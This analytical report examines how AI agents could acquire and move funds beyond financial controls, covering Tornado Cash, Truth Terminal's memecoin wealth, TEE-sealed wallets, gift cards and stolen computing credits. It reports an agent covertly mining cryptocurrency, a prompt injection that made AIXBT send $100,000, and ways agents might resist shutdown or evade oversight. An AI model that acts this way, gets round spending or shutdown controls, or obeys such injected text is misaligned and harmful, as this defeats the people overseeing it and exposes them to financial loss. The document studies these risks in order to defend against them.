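Prosecutors have pursued developers of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering in May 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him on the unresolved charges.

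Storm's supporters argue that he published a tool and never held anyone's money, so he should not be held responsible for how strangers used it. Prosecutors argued that he knew criminals were using Tornado Cash, profited from it and could have changed the website that most people used to reach it. The outcome will matter to other developers, but the mixer's central programs would keep accepting deposits even if Storm went to prison.

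An AI agent's wallet could work the same way. If its developer puts the spending rules into a program that nobody can change, the developer will be unable to obey a court order to stop the agent's payments. A law could require developers to keep a way to intervene, as the GENIUS Act already does for stablecoin issuers, but it would have to apply before they release the program.

### How AI might change sanctions evasion

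Aaron Arnold, who served on the UN panel that monitored North Korea until 2021, expects AI to make this kind of laundering much harder to stop. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), his paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, where AI helps with single tasks such as forging a document, from AI-enabled evasion, where it runs a whole scheme. He thinks AI-enabled evasion will arrive within a few years. A sanctioned government might tell a group of agents to move a certain sum to a foreign account with as little risk of detection as possible, and leave them to manage the shell companies and wallets.

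North Korea already uses AI for parts of the work. MSMT reports that its hackers have used ChatGPT to write convincing messages and malicious code, and that its IT workers use AI to invent job applicants. TRM Labs believes that the thieves in April 2026 used AI to choose targets and plan their attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). After the Binance theft, the money quickly went through thousands of transactions, which points to heavy automation. Ordinary scripts can do that, so it is weak evidence that agents made their own decisions.

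Most of Arnold's paper is a forecast, as he acknowledges. His strongest point is that AI agents would be harder to stop than people. Investigators have long tried to break up criminal networks by arresting the few members everyone else depends on, because replacing someone with the right contacts may take months. They also catch evaders through careless paperwork, such as the same address on two supposedly unrelated companies. An agent makes fewer clerical errors, and if one copy is shut down, someone can start another immediately.

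But Arnold's agents still work for a government that wants ordinary money. They can replace the people who fill in forms and move tokens, but somebody has to accept stablecoins and put yuan in a bank account. AI would give the brokers who do this for North Korea more business without removing the need for them, and police could still arrest them if their government allowed it.

### What an AI agent could do without North Korea's brokers

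An agent acting for itself, or for an owner who has abandoned it, might need only computing power, which some sellers provide in exchange for cryptocurrency. Such an agent could do without a broker and so skip the stage of laundering at which North Korea is most exposed.

An AI agent would also need far less money than North Korea. The Munchables thieves cashed out only about one ten-thousandth of what they stole, but that $6,220 would keep the agent in the earlier example, which spends $8 a day on its model, running for more than two years. Controls that recover 95% of a large theft would be a major success against North Korea but might make no difference to an agent. Training a powerful model, however, would take millions of dollars' worth of computing, which the agent would have to buy from companies that notice customers of that size.

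Small sums also attract less attention. Companies and police forces on several continents followed the Bybit money, partly because Bybit was paying rewards. Nobody can search that widely for the money from each of the 158,000 thefts from personal wallets that Fortune reported for 2025. Money that an agent earned honestly or received as a gift would be even harder to identify, because no victim would report the address. AI personas have already received gifts of tokens.

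North Korea's remote IT workers earned an estimated $350 million to $800 million in 2024, mostly by doing real programming work under false names, according to MSMT. Their employers paid them willingly, so tracing stolen tokens would not have found them. The workers depend on helpers abroad who lend them identities and receive company laptops. An AI agent that found clients willing to pay in stablecoins would need fewer helpers, although many employers would still want to see a face and an identity document.

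A person would find 5,800 separate transfers exhausting, but software could attempt them all in an afternoon if the transfer services had enough money. An agent would still have to wait out a 14-day delay, as a person would. To slow agents down in the regulated system, Arnold proposes "circuit breakers" that would stop a chain of automatic payments for human review if, for example, it crossed ten countries in ten seconds. An agent could avoid this by waiting an hour between payments, but the delay would give investigators time to respond.

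In other ways, an agent would be weaker than North Korea, because it would have no government to shelter it and no diplomats to deny what it had done. China may see reasons to leave North Korea's brokers alone, but it would have little reason to protect a hosting company that served a runaway agent with no ties to any country. An agent that belonged to an intelligence service would still have these advantages.

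North Korea's hackers can wait months before they spend stolen bitcoin, but an AI agent on rented servers has to keep paying for them, and each payment gives the seller a chance to check where the tokens came from. A hosting company could check the sending address against lists of stolen funds, much as exchanges do. Arnold goes further and wants cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to run networks of agents. Privacy law may be an obstacle, and the computing threshold would have to be very low to catch an agent that costs $8 a day.

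## Truth Terminal and AI personas with crypto wealth

An AI agent can acquire cryptocurrency through gifts, without stealing or earning it. Strangers gave Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on the social network X, most of its fortune, and its holdings passed $66 million in early 2025. This wealth did not free it from its owner, which suggests that money alone is not enough to make an agent independent.

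### Ayrey's experiment and Andreessen's bitcoin

In March 2024, Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from New Zealand, had two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other without a human, according to Solana Compass' *Truth Terminal*. Over more than 9,000 conversations, the models invented a joke religion based on Goatse, an obscene image that pranksters have tricked people into viewing since 1999. Ayrey then trained a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, partly on his own chats with Claude. He gave it an account on X, where it first posted on June 17.

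The chatbot reads its feed and drafts replies, but it cannot post them without Ayrey. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (Walker, 2025) reports that if a draft looks dangerous, he asks for alternatives and picks the one he thinks best represents the model's intent. Ayrey feels bound by the model's choices ("I can't cheat. I have to let it tweet"), but nothing except his own rule requires him to follow them.

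In July 2024, the chatbot talked on X with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It asked for "a CPU to call my own", $10,000 to $15,000 for tuning the model, and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" in case it could no longer make money, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin, which he called a no-strings-attached grant.

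Ayrey says Andreessen privately checked that the chatbot was autonomous before making the grant. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey, who could change the chatbot's code or shut it down at any time. Software cannot own bitcoin, so Ayrey was probably the legal recipient, whatever Andreessen believed.

The chatbot did have some influence over Ayrey, who controlled it. He said in CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness". An agent that can persuade the person who holds the key may not need the key itself, as long as that person remains persuaded.

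### Strangers create GOAT

On October 10, 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of the chatbot's posts with a link to Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a new memecoin (a crypto token based on a joke). Ayrey says that neither he nor the chatbot created it. He asked the model several times whether it endorsed GOAT, got a yes each time, and approved the post.

Another X user then prompted the chatbot to set up a wallet on the Solana blockchain. Strangers quickly sent it 1.93 million GOAT, worth about $635,000, according to Arkham's *Terminal Of Truths* (2024). They also sent other memecoins, possibly as marketing, since a mention by a well-known account can raise a token's price. When GOAT reached $0.52 later that month, the 1.93 million tokens were worth $1 million.

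On October 20, the chatbot misspelled "groups". Some traders took this as proof that a human was writing the posts and sold their tokens, and GOAT fell nearly 60%, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. The typo was not proof, because language models can also make spelling mistakes. In response, Ayrey disclosed that he controlled the chatbot's wallet and personally held 1.25 million GOAT, worth $490,000. He said he had not traded any of it, but he was approving posts that could change the value of his tokens.

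GOAT peaked at $1.36 on November 17, 2024, according to CoinMarketCap's *Goatseus Maximus price*. At that price, all the tokens together were worth more than $1.3 billion. By August 2026, their total value had fallen 99%, to $14.1 million, according to CoinGecko's *Goatseus Maximus*. The 1.93 million tokens that made the chatbot a millionaire would then have been worth about $27,000.

The chatbot's whole portfolio peaked a little later, in early 2025. Walker gives two figures for the peak, about $50 million and more than $66 million. Solana Compass reports that the value has since fallen a long way, but gives no current total.

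Even the peak figures probably overstate what the holdings could have sold for, because selling a lot of a memecoin drives its price down. In January 2025, Ayrey arranged a private sale of 15 million Fartcoin, another memecoin that strangers had created from the chatbot's output. The coins were worth nearly $22 million at the price CryptoRank quoted that month. The buyer was supposed to hold them long term so that the sale would not crash the market.

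### Who held the keys and who owed tax

On October 29, 2024, attackers used fake documents to impersonate Ayrey to the company that managed his web domain, then took over his personal X account and promoted a token there. They made about $600,000 but did not gain access to Truth Terminal's account or wallets.

A month later, Ayrey began moving the chatbot's funds to a wallet that pays out only when several keyholders sign, according to CoinGape's *GOAT Price At Risk?*. He promised not to trade until he had published rules for governing the wallet. By December, withdrawals needed the approval of Ayrey and other members of a Truth Terminal council.

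In January 2025, Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the wallets and the project's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* describes it as a short-term solution, with the ultimate goal of making the chatbot autonomous. Walker calls the foundation the Truth Collective, a planned non-profit that would own the assets until the law allows AIs to own property and pay taxes. According to Solana Compass, the project's roadmap still lists the "legal container" as in progress, so the transfer may not be complete.

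| Period | Who could move the money | Who approved posts | Who would probably owe any tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to November 2024 | Ayrey | Ayrey | Ayrey |
| From late November 2024 | Ayrey and other keyholders together | Ayrey | Ayrey |
| From early 2025 | Ayrey and the council | Ayrey | The non-profit, once it owned the tokens |

The owner of an asset generally owes the tax on it, and the chatbot could not own anything. Ayrey had said he planned to give it legal authority over its wallet, but Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)*, doubted that this would persuade the IRS, the American tax agency. Ayrey is from New Zealand, so that country's tax authority may have had a stronger claim than the IRS.

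The timing of a tax could matter more than the rate. If a country taxed the 1.93 million GOAT as income at 30% when they were worth $1 million, the owner would owe $300,000. If the owner had kept the tokens until August 2026, selling them all then would have covered less than a tenth of that bill.

### Agents that can spend without asking

People posted instructions to try to trick Truth Terminal into sending them money. Lazar calls these attempts pointless because the chatbot could act only through Ayrey. An agent that can sign payments itself lacks this protection.

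*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes two expensive failures. An attacker injected commands into AIXBT, a popular persona with its own cryptocurrency, and made it send $100,000 worth of ether. Lobstar Wilde, an agent built with OpenClaw, tried to tip someone about $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000.

Neither agent needed a human to approve its payment, and no bank could reverse either one. A rule requiring a second signature on payments above $1,000 would probably have stopped both. It would also have taken little staff time, since only the larger payments would have needed review.

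These agents had more power to spend than Truth Terminal, but a developer with a copy of the key could still empty the wallet.

### Keys that the owner cannot read

Some developers try to keep the key from themselves as well. They run the agent in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a computer chip that can hide a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of how the two technologies can be combined, explain the security properties that make this possible. In principle, it works like this:

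1. The developer loads the agent's program into the TEE.
2. The program generates a wallet key there and never reveals it.
3. The chip produces a signed certificate that identifies the program it is running, so outsiders can check that nobody has replaced it.
4. The program signs payments inside the TEE and releases only the signed transfers.

Marino and Juels cite a partnership between ElizaOS, a framework for building crypto agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network of computers with TEEs. The partnership lets developers deploy agents they call "trustless", meaning that users do not have to trust the person running the machine.

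If the program has no instruction for handing over the money, its developer cannot simply take it, even under a court order. However, a developer who can update the program could add an instruction to empty the wallet. The chip's certificate shows which program is running, but someone still has to read that program to find out who can change it.

Sealing the key also doesn't keep the machine running. The operator can unplug it, or a hosting company can end the rental. The tokens would stay in the wallet, but if no other TEE had a copy of the key, nobody could ever spend them.

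Allen and colleagues describe subtler attacks, in which the operator interrupts a TEE and restores an earlier saved state, erasing everything the agent has stored since then. An agent that had just paid a supplier $500 might lose its record of the payment and pay again, even though the first payment would still be on the blockchain. Researchers have designed networks of machines that keep track of the latest state, but Allen and colleagues warn that attempts to use blockchains for this are often flawed.

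Running the agent on many operators' machines would make it harder to switch off, because if one operator refused to cooperate, the others could keep it running. But if the agent sends its requests to a commercial model outside the TEE, the model's provider can still cut it off. Running the model inside the TEE as well would remove that weakness, but would make computing slower and more expensive.

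### Marino and Juels on crypto harms

Bill Marino, of the University of Cambridge, and Ari Juels, of Cornell Tech, argue that cryptocurrency and smart contracts let agents cause kinds of harm that ordinary money does not. They attribute this to four properties of crypto:

- sovereignty: no bank or government sits in the middle of a payment and can stop it
- immutability: nobody can reverse a completed transfer, or in most cases change a smart contract once it is on the blockchain
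- pseudonymity: payments come from addresses instead of named people
- trustless transactions: a contract can pay automatically when its conditions are met, so strangers can do business without trusting each other

In Marino and Juels's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent creates a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. They use the example to illustrate three kinds of harm, including what they call autonomy and anonymity. Autonomy means that the contract may be impossible to remove and could keep attracting victims after someone shuts down the agent. Investigators may also be unable to connect the contract to the agent or tell how many other agents are running similar schemes, which is the harm of anonymity.

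The third harm is automaticity. The agent could recruit accomplices by publishing a contract that offers a reward for a crime. The guaranteed payment might attract someone who would never have trusted an anonymous client, and that person might not know that an AI had made the offer.

An agent may also get access to cryptocurrency even if nobody gives it a wallet. Marino and Juels cite researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba who found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

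They therefore want developers to test whether each agent can use crypto before releasing it, and to check whether agents with access tend to create scams or hide payments. For agents already in use, they suggest spending limits, wallets that need a human signature, reversible transactions and contracts with a kill switch. Exchanges and wallet companies could watch for suspicious activity by agents. Platforms that can freeze tokens could require a fingerprint, face scan or other proof of human approval for unusual payments.

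Marino and Juels want these restrictions to apply only to agents, because other crypto users would object to them. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that pseudonymity makes agents difficult to tell from humans. Testing before release avoids this problem, though someone who builds an agent from an open-weight model can skip the tests.

Marino and Juels concede that exchanges' identity checks, stablecoin freezes and the public ledger make crypto less lawless than its four properties suggest. The freezes after the Binance theft show how much such controls can matter. Marino and Juels' argument is strongest for smart contracts that nobody controls, since these can keep running whatever happens to their creator, as Tornado Cash did.

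### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since it can then earn and spend on its own. Allen and colleagues reject this claim because it confuses two kinds of autonomy. An agent has "intelligence autonomy" if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules, and "execution autonomy" if it can resist tampering and shutdown.

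A crypto wallet lets an agent make payments without waiting for a human, a service that banks and card companies can also offer. This automates payments but doesn't make the agent more autonomous. Many agents can already decide a good deal on their own, and a wallet doesn't add to that ability. The people running the agent can also still shut down its model or servers, however much money it has.

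Truth Terminal supports this view, because it had tens of millions of dollars and still could not publish a post without Ayrey. Ayrey told Walker that giving it full autonomy would be easy but "irresponsible".

The survey and Marino and Juels's paper disagree less than they seem to. Juels co-wrote both, and the survey lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto and decentralisation. The survey argues that a wallet alone does not prevent a shutdown. Marino and Juels are more concerned with the harm an agent can do before a shutdown, and with contracts that continue afterwards. Both points could hold for the pyramid scheme, if someone switched off the agent but its victims kept losing money.

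They differ on how much the off switch matters. It is reassuring if the operator is paying attention and wants to stop the agent. It is less reassuring if the operator has disappeared or is profiting from the harm, because outsiders then have to find the machines and persuade someone else to turn them off.

Researchers could test how serious this problem is by giving an agent a funded crypto wallet, an open-weight model and rented servers in several countries, then asking a separate team to find and stop it without the operator's help. In a second trial, the same agent would pay by card. If the team stopped both within hours, the result would strongly support the survey's reassurance. If the agent with the wallet kept running for months but the one with the card did not, that would be strong evidence for Marino and Juels, since the only difference would be the means of payment.

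Records of real incidents would also help if they showed who stopped each agent, how long it took and how much harm continued through its contracts. The failures of AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde show that agents can lose money quickly, but they leave the question open because outsiders did not have to stop either agent against its operator's wishes.

### What the wealth could buy

The agent in the earlier example spends $8 a day on its model. At that rate, Andreessen's $50,000 would last about 17 years, and even the $27,000 that the first GOAT tokens were worth in August 2026 would last more than nine. The collapse of the memecoins, which would ruin an investor, might therefore make little difference to an agent whose only goal was to stay online.

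Truth Terminal's website lists more ambitious goals, including "invest in stocks and real estate" and planting a lot of trees. It also asked Ayrey about buying a yacht, and when he explained that $50,000 was too little, it asked whether there were any cheaper ones, according to the Vietnamese site Index.vn. These purchases would bring it into contact with regulated firms to very different degrees:

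| Purchase | Regulated firm it would probably meet | What it would still need from people |
|---|---|---|
| Other crypto tokens | None, if it used a decentralised exchange | Nothing |
| Model access or servers | None, if the seller took crypto directly | A seller willing to keep serving it |
| Freelance work | An exchange, when the worker cashed out | A worker willing to take crypto |
| Its own computer | The shop's bank or card processor, unless the shop took crypto | Someone to receive it and plug it in |
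| Shares | A broker that identifies its customers | A legal owner |
| A house, or land for trees | Usually a bank | A legal owner and someone to sign the contract |

Financial firms would therefore have a better chance of stopping the chatbot from buying a house than from renting another server, even though the server would do far more to keep it running.

Truth Terminal, which had nearly 250,000 followers by October 2025, could also pay people in tokens, without using a bank, to spread its posts. Kevin Munger, a political scientist quoted by Walker, expects people to use similar tools "to convince people to send their owners money". In that case, it would be the owner who had to find an exchange or a broker to cash out.

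Much larger purchases would be harder. An agent that held $66 million in memecoins and wanted to train its own powerful model would first have to find buyers for the tokens, as Ayrey did for the Fartcoin.

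## Gift cards, prepaid value, computing credits and barter

An agent can sometimes get a server without money. Someone can give it a prepaid card number or the key to an account that holds computing credits, or a hosting company can let it work in exchange for space on a machine. None of these transfers has to pass through a bank account or a crypto exchange. How much an agent could do with them depends on how much value each can carry and how soon somebody notices.

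### Why small prepaid cards need no name

A closed-loop card, like a coffee chain's gift card, works only at one retailer or a defined group of shops. An open-loop card carries a card network's brand and works at most shops that take cards. FinCEN (2011) extended American AML rules to both kinds but exempted most cards that people buy as presents.

Closed-loop cards are exempt up to $2,000 a day. Open-loop cards are exempt up to $1,000 if the holder cannot use them with foreign merchants, transfer the money to another user, or reload them anywhere but a bank. The rule also pushes shops to adopt procedures that stop one person from buying more than $10,000 of prepaid value in a day, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) explained, but each shop counts only its own sales.

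The case for the exemption is that closed-loop cards are poorly suited to money laundering. Holders usually cannot turn them back into cash, and retailers told FinCEN that most cards held $500 or less. Police forces wanted stricter rules, warning that criminals could use large amounts of closed-loop value to buy electronics and resell them. The $2,000 threshold was a compromise between the two sides.

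In October 2025, American investigators described Chinese crime groups that drain stolen gift cards to buy iPhones and laptops, which they ship to China for resale. Bloomberg Government's *China Gangs Exploit US Gift Cards to Move Stolen Cash, DHS Says* (2025) called this a billion-dollar criminal economy.

The argument about cash is weaker still for an AI agent. A card that works at only one company is a nuisance to a launderer, who wants money that can buy anything, but an agent that wants only computing power would lose nothing if that company sold cloud computing. The ban on foreign merchants would hardly limit the agent either, since several of the largest model providers and cloud companies are American.

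The European Union has much lower limits. Its 2018 anti-money-laundering directive, which applies until the new regulation replaces it in July 2027, caps anonymous prepaid cards at €150 and requires issuers to identify anyone who spends more than €50 in a single online payment. The agent in the earlier example, which uses $8 of model access a day, could run for about three weeks on a full European card and for 125 days on a $1,000 American one. Gift cards for a single chain of shops are mostly exempt from the European limits, because EU law does not treat them as electronic money.

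### What gift-card fraud shows about scale

Scammers often tell their victims to buy gift cards and read out the numbers. Americans reported losing $212 million this way in 2024, with an average loss of more than $5,150, according to *Scams and Fraud*, a policy document from AARP, the American organisation for older people. At $500 a card, a victim would need at least eleven cards to lose that much, and can buy them all without giving a name. Losses in the first three quarters of 2025 came to $198.8 million, 26% more than a year earlier, according to the market research firm EMARKETER.

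People lose far more through ordinary payment methods than through gift cards. Reported fraud losses in the United States totalled $15.9 billion in 2025, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). More than $4 billion of that went by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, according to AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026). Criminals evidently accept identity checks when they want to move large sums, probably because a victim can send $50,000 in one transfer but would need a hundred $500 gift cards to send the same amount.

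The gift-card figures are certainly too low, since most victims never report a fraud. The FTC (2025) cites a study of nine of its own cases in which only 6.7% of victims reported the fraud when the average loss was above $1,000. If that rate held for gift cards, the true loss in 2024 would have been about $3.2 billion. The official figures also leave out many thefts from cards that people bought for their own use. According to the news organisation ProPublica, thieves have taken $300 million this way from Target's customers alone.

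A victim who pays by gift card has little chance of getting the money back. The FTC's *Open Letter On Gift Card Scams Against Older Adults* warns that the scammer can spend the card, sell it, or use it to buy goods for resale before the victim suspects anything. One ring laundered about $7 million in fraudulently obtained cards, and a victim whom ProPublica interviewed could not recover her $2,000. Bank transfers are easier to stop. In 2024, the FBI asked banks to freeze the money in 2,651 cases with reported losses of $651.5 million, and the banks froze $469 million, or 72%. The rate for all fraudulent bank transfers must be much lower, because these figures cover only cases that somebody reported quickly enough for the FBI to act.

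Gift cards resell for less than their face value. Krebs on Security (2015), a site that covers cybercrime, found cards for restaurants and petrol stations selling at discounts of 3% to 15%. Cards from shops that give store credit for returned goods sold at discounts of 20% to 30%. An agent would often have to accept this discount, because it could not buy computing power with a coffee chain's card and would first have to exchange the card for something that it could use.

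People have traded gift cards and prepaid cards on a large scale. Paxful, a website where people exchanged cash, gift cards and prepaid cards for cryptocurrency, handled more than 26.7 million trades worth nearly $3 billion between January 2017 and September 2019, according to the IRS's *Virtual asset trading platform sentenced for violating the travel act*. The trades averaged about $112 and included every kind of payment, so gift cards made up only part of the total.

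At a 15% discount, the agent in the earlier example would need about $3,400 of gift cards a year, or seven $500 cards, which one owner could easily buy at a supermarket. An operation that used $28,000 of computing a day would need about 66 of these cards daily, as well as people to buy them and people to resell them to. The Chinese groups manage something comparable because they have members who visit shops, carry laptops and pack boxes. An agent would have to hire people to do this, and each of them could lead the police to the others.

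### A stolen key worth $600,000

Computing credits are more useful to an agent than gift cards because the agent can spend them directly on computing, without converting them first. A credit is a balance with a model provider or cloud company that the customer can spend only on that company's services. The customer's software draws on the balance with an API key, a string of characters that tells the provider which account to charge. Anyone who has the key can usually spend the balance.

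In March 2026, someone stole a key of this kind from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The thief used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026). That is roughly $28,600 a day, enough to run about 3,600 agents like the one in the earlier example for the whole three weeks. The key gave access only to models that were already public.

METR gives several reasons why it took so long to notice. Its staff routinely run very large tests, so heavy use and odd error messages did not stand out. Its dashboard did not show everyone the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding the rate limit. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so no bill arrived and spending had no natural ceiling. At the time, nobody could set a spending limit on a key like this one.

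In a second, faster theft in February 2026, somebody used a compromised key from a small software company in Mexico to run up about $82,300 in charges for Google's Gemini models in roughly two days. The company normally spent $180 a month, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). By early March, Google had not agreed to reduce the bill.

Two cases cannot show how common such thefts are, and the largest losses are the most likely to become news. But criminals seem to want this kind of access. In May, hackers mounted a sustained attack on METR. They appeared to be after money and may have been looking for access to advanced models. They relied heavily on AI agents to search for weaknesses. METR found no sign that they reached any private data.

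### Why a bank cannot see credits change hands

Suppose a design studio pays a model provider $5,000 in advance by card. The card issuer authorises the payment and records it accurately. A month later, an employee gives the studio's key to a friend, whose agent uses $3,000 of the balance. The provider subtracts $3,000 from the studio's account and logs the requests under the studio's name. No money moves when the agent uses the balance, so the issuer has no payment to authorise or report as suspicious, and the travel rule doesn't apply.

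The $600,000 in METR's case existed only as a balance on the developer's own computers, so no bank had even a first payment to record. Only the developer or METR could have noticed the balance shrinking.

American payment rules do not quite cover such balances. FinCEN has said that a road-toll account that refills automatically from the driver's bank account or card counts as closed-loop prepaid access. A model provider's prepaid balance works in much the same way, so it would probably be exempt up to $2,000. Even above that amount, the rule concerns the sale of prepaid value. The employee in the example sold nothing, and the provider never learned that the user had changed.

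Willing transfers may be harder to stop than thefts. A customer whose key is stolen wants it cancelled and will complain as soon as the bill arrives. If a start-up has $20,000 of promotional credits that will expire in a month, its founder may gladly let someone else use them for half their value. Providers' terms usually forbid this, but neither side has a reason to report it. The provider would have to work out from the requests alone that someone else was making them.

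### Game currencies and platform balances

Many online games have their own currency, which players earn or buy and then spend on weapons or costumes. Players also sell it to each other for real money, often against the game company's rules. An account may need only an email address, and an agent could play well enough to earn currency. It would then need a buyer who paid in something it could use elsewhere, such as a stablecoin.

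The game company sees every transfer and can reverse it, delete the currency or ban the account without a court order. It can also change what players may trade. In October 2019, Valve stopped players of *Counter-Strike* from trading newly bought keys, which open boxes of decorative items. The company said it believed that nearly all of the keys people were trading or selling came from fraud. Players could still buy and use the keys, so the change had little effect on honest players.

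Balances on work platforms might suit an agent better. Suppose a freelance marketplace lets sellers spend their earnings on other sellers' services. An agent could earn $900 by translating documents for a month, then use it to hire a programmer on the same site. It would face an identity check only when it tried to withdraw the money to a bank. But the marketplace can read the job descriptions and often the messages, so it would know much more about what the agent was doing than a bank would.

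### Work in exchange for hosting

Barter leaves no balance for anyone to freeze. A small hosting company might give an agent a server worth $40 a month if the agent answers its customers' questions at night. American tax law treats the value of bartered services as income, so the company should declare it, but its tax return would not necessarily show that the other party was an AI agent. An agent could also trade data, or run part of another agent's task for some of that agent's credits.

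Barter is slow to arrange because each side must want what the other has, which economists call the double coincidence of wants. A hosting company, for example, may already have enough help, or may need work an agent can't do, such as plumbing. Money exists largely to avoid this search. An agent can search faster than a person, and could write to a thousand hosting companies in an afternoon, but it would still have to find one that needs its work.

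The host also learns more about the agent than a seller who only takes a payment, because it talks to the agent and depends on its work. The host controls the machine, so it can switch the agent off in seconds, but it may not want to. A host that would otherwise have to pay a human $3,000 a month to do the same job has a good reason to ignore complaints about what else the agent is doing.

### Which channels could support a large operation

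The channels differ most in how long they last. The table leaves out cryptocurrency.

| Channel | Typical size | Discount | Speed | Identity check | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop gift card | Usually $500 or less | 3–30% in 2015 | Minutes to spend, longer to resell | None below $2,000 a day in the US | The retailer or brand |
| Open-loop prepaid card | Up to $1,000 in the US, €150 in the EU | None if spent directly | Seconds | None below those limits | The issuer or card network |
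| Stolen or lent computing credits | $82,000 and $600,000 in two known thefts | None if used directly | Seconds | Only on the original customer | The model provider or cloud company |
| Game currency or platform balance | Usually small | Depends on the buyer | Minutes inside the platform | Often only an email address | The platform |
| Barter | What one host will give | None, but a long search | Days or weeks | None required | The host |

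Any of these could keep a single cheap agent running. The agent in the earlier example costs less than $3,000 a year, which could be covered by a few gift cards, a tiny fraction of the credits stolen from METR, or an arrangement with one friendly host. To cut off such an agent, regulators would have to close all of these sources, and they have little chance of doing so.

Only stolen credits have supplied computing power on a large scale, and at that scale they last only a few weeks. To sustain METR's rate of loss for a year, a thief would need about 17 consecutive thefts of the same size, each of which would alert another victim and another provider. Small thefts could continue much longer, because a company that spends $10,000 a day on models may never notice another $8.

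Credits also buy a narrower range of things than the same amount of money. METR's key could be used only to send requests to finished models, not to pay for a programmer, a building or the thousands of chips needed to train a new model.

Gift cards can move hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but mostly because large numbers of people buy, carry and resell them. Game currencies and barter would be hard to scale even that far. A big operation could use gift cards for small purchases and credits for computing, which might keep each channel below the level that attracts attention. But this would take far more coordination than using one company bank account, which a shell company can obtain fairly easily, so an owner with money and a nominee would have little reason to use gift cards.

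### Issuers and cloud companies as chokepoints

Supporters of financial controls can reply that every channel in the table except barter runs through a company that keeps the records and can refuse to honour the value. Denton's argument about a few large institutions may therefore still hold if those institutions include firms that are not banks.

Retailers can restrict gift card purchases and freeze suspicious funds. In 2018, Target suddenly stopped letting customers buy gift cards with other gift cards, and Best Buy did the same days later, The Intercept (2018) reported. Walmart began tracking balance enquiries from overseas in February 2016 and found about 10,600 suspicious transactions worth $4.4 million. It froze the money in July 2017, according to *Walmart Thwarts $4 Million in Gift Card Scams*, published by the convenience shop trade body NACS.

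Walmart's project took 17 months from the first tracking to the freeze, and it caught an average of $415 per transaction. Retailers also earn money from gift cards, because customers typically spend more than the card is worth, so a retailer that makes the cards harder to buy loses sales. A card network, by contrast, could drop Backpage at almost no cost. ProPublica found that Walmart had resisted tougher enforcement for about a decade while promising regulators that it would improve. Walmart replied that it had a robust anti-fraud programme and had refunded $4 million to victims of gift-card fraud, according to Slashdot.

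A rule requiring cloud companies to identify whoever rents their machines would be the computing equivalent of a bank's customer check. The US Department of Commerce proposed such a rule on January 29, 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the proposal rests on executive orders from January 2021 and October 2023. It would require American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The aim was to stop foreign attackers from using American machines to attack infrastructure or train large AI models.

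President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but he had signed the 2021 order himself at the end of his first term. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposed rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Cloud companies have no duty under the rule unless the Commerce Department issues a final version.

Export law covers a little of the same ground. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that a company may need a licence to provide American chips or cloud services for Chinese AI models if it has "knowledge" of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, Kharon reported. Public information can count as knowledge, but a company that never asks who its customers are will seldom have any. Regulators have gone further with chip manufacturing, where a January 2025 rule introduced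 a "Know Your Customer" vetting form, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026).

METR mentions in a footnote that some AI developers already check customers voluntarily before giving them access to certain models. A legal duty would reach the companies that don't, and would make it harder for an agent to open its own account with a prepaid card. But the 2024 proposal would have done less than its name suggests, because it concerned foreign customers. An American renting a server for a harmful agent would only have had to show that they were American.

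Customer checks would also have prevented neither theft. The developer that gave METR its credits knew who METR was, and the thief spent three weeks using the account of a customer who would have passed any identity check. A cap of $5,000 a day on the key would have cut the loss from about $600,000 to $105,000. An alert at three times the normal rate might have ended the theft from the Mexican company within minutes.

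Providers can build such limits more easily than banks can, because they already count every request. Whether they do may depend on who pays for a theft. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, which gives issuers a strong reason to detect fraud quickly. If a customer whose key is stolen has to pay the whole bill, the provider earns money from the thief's requests and has much less reason to detect the theft quickly. After suffering a theft itself, METR added spending alerts to its keys wherever providers allowed it.

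## Who loses access when financial controls tighten

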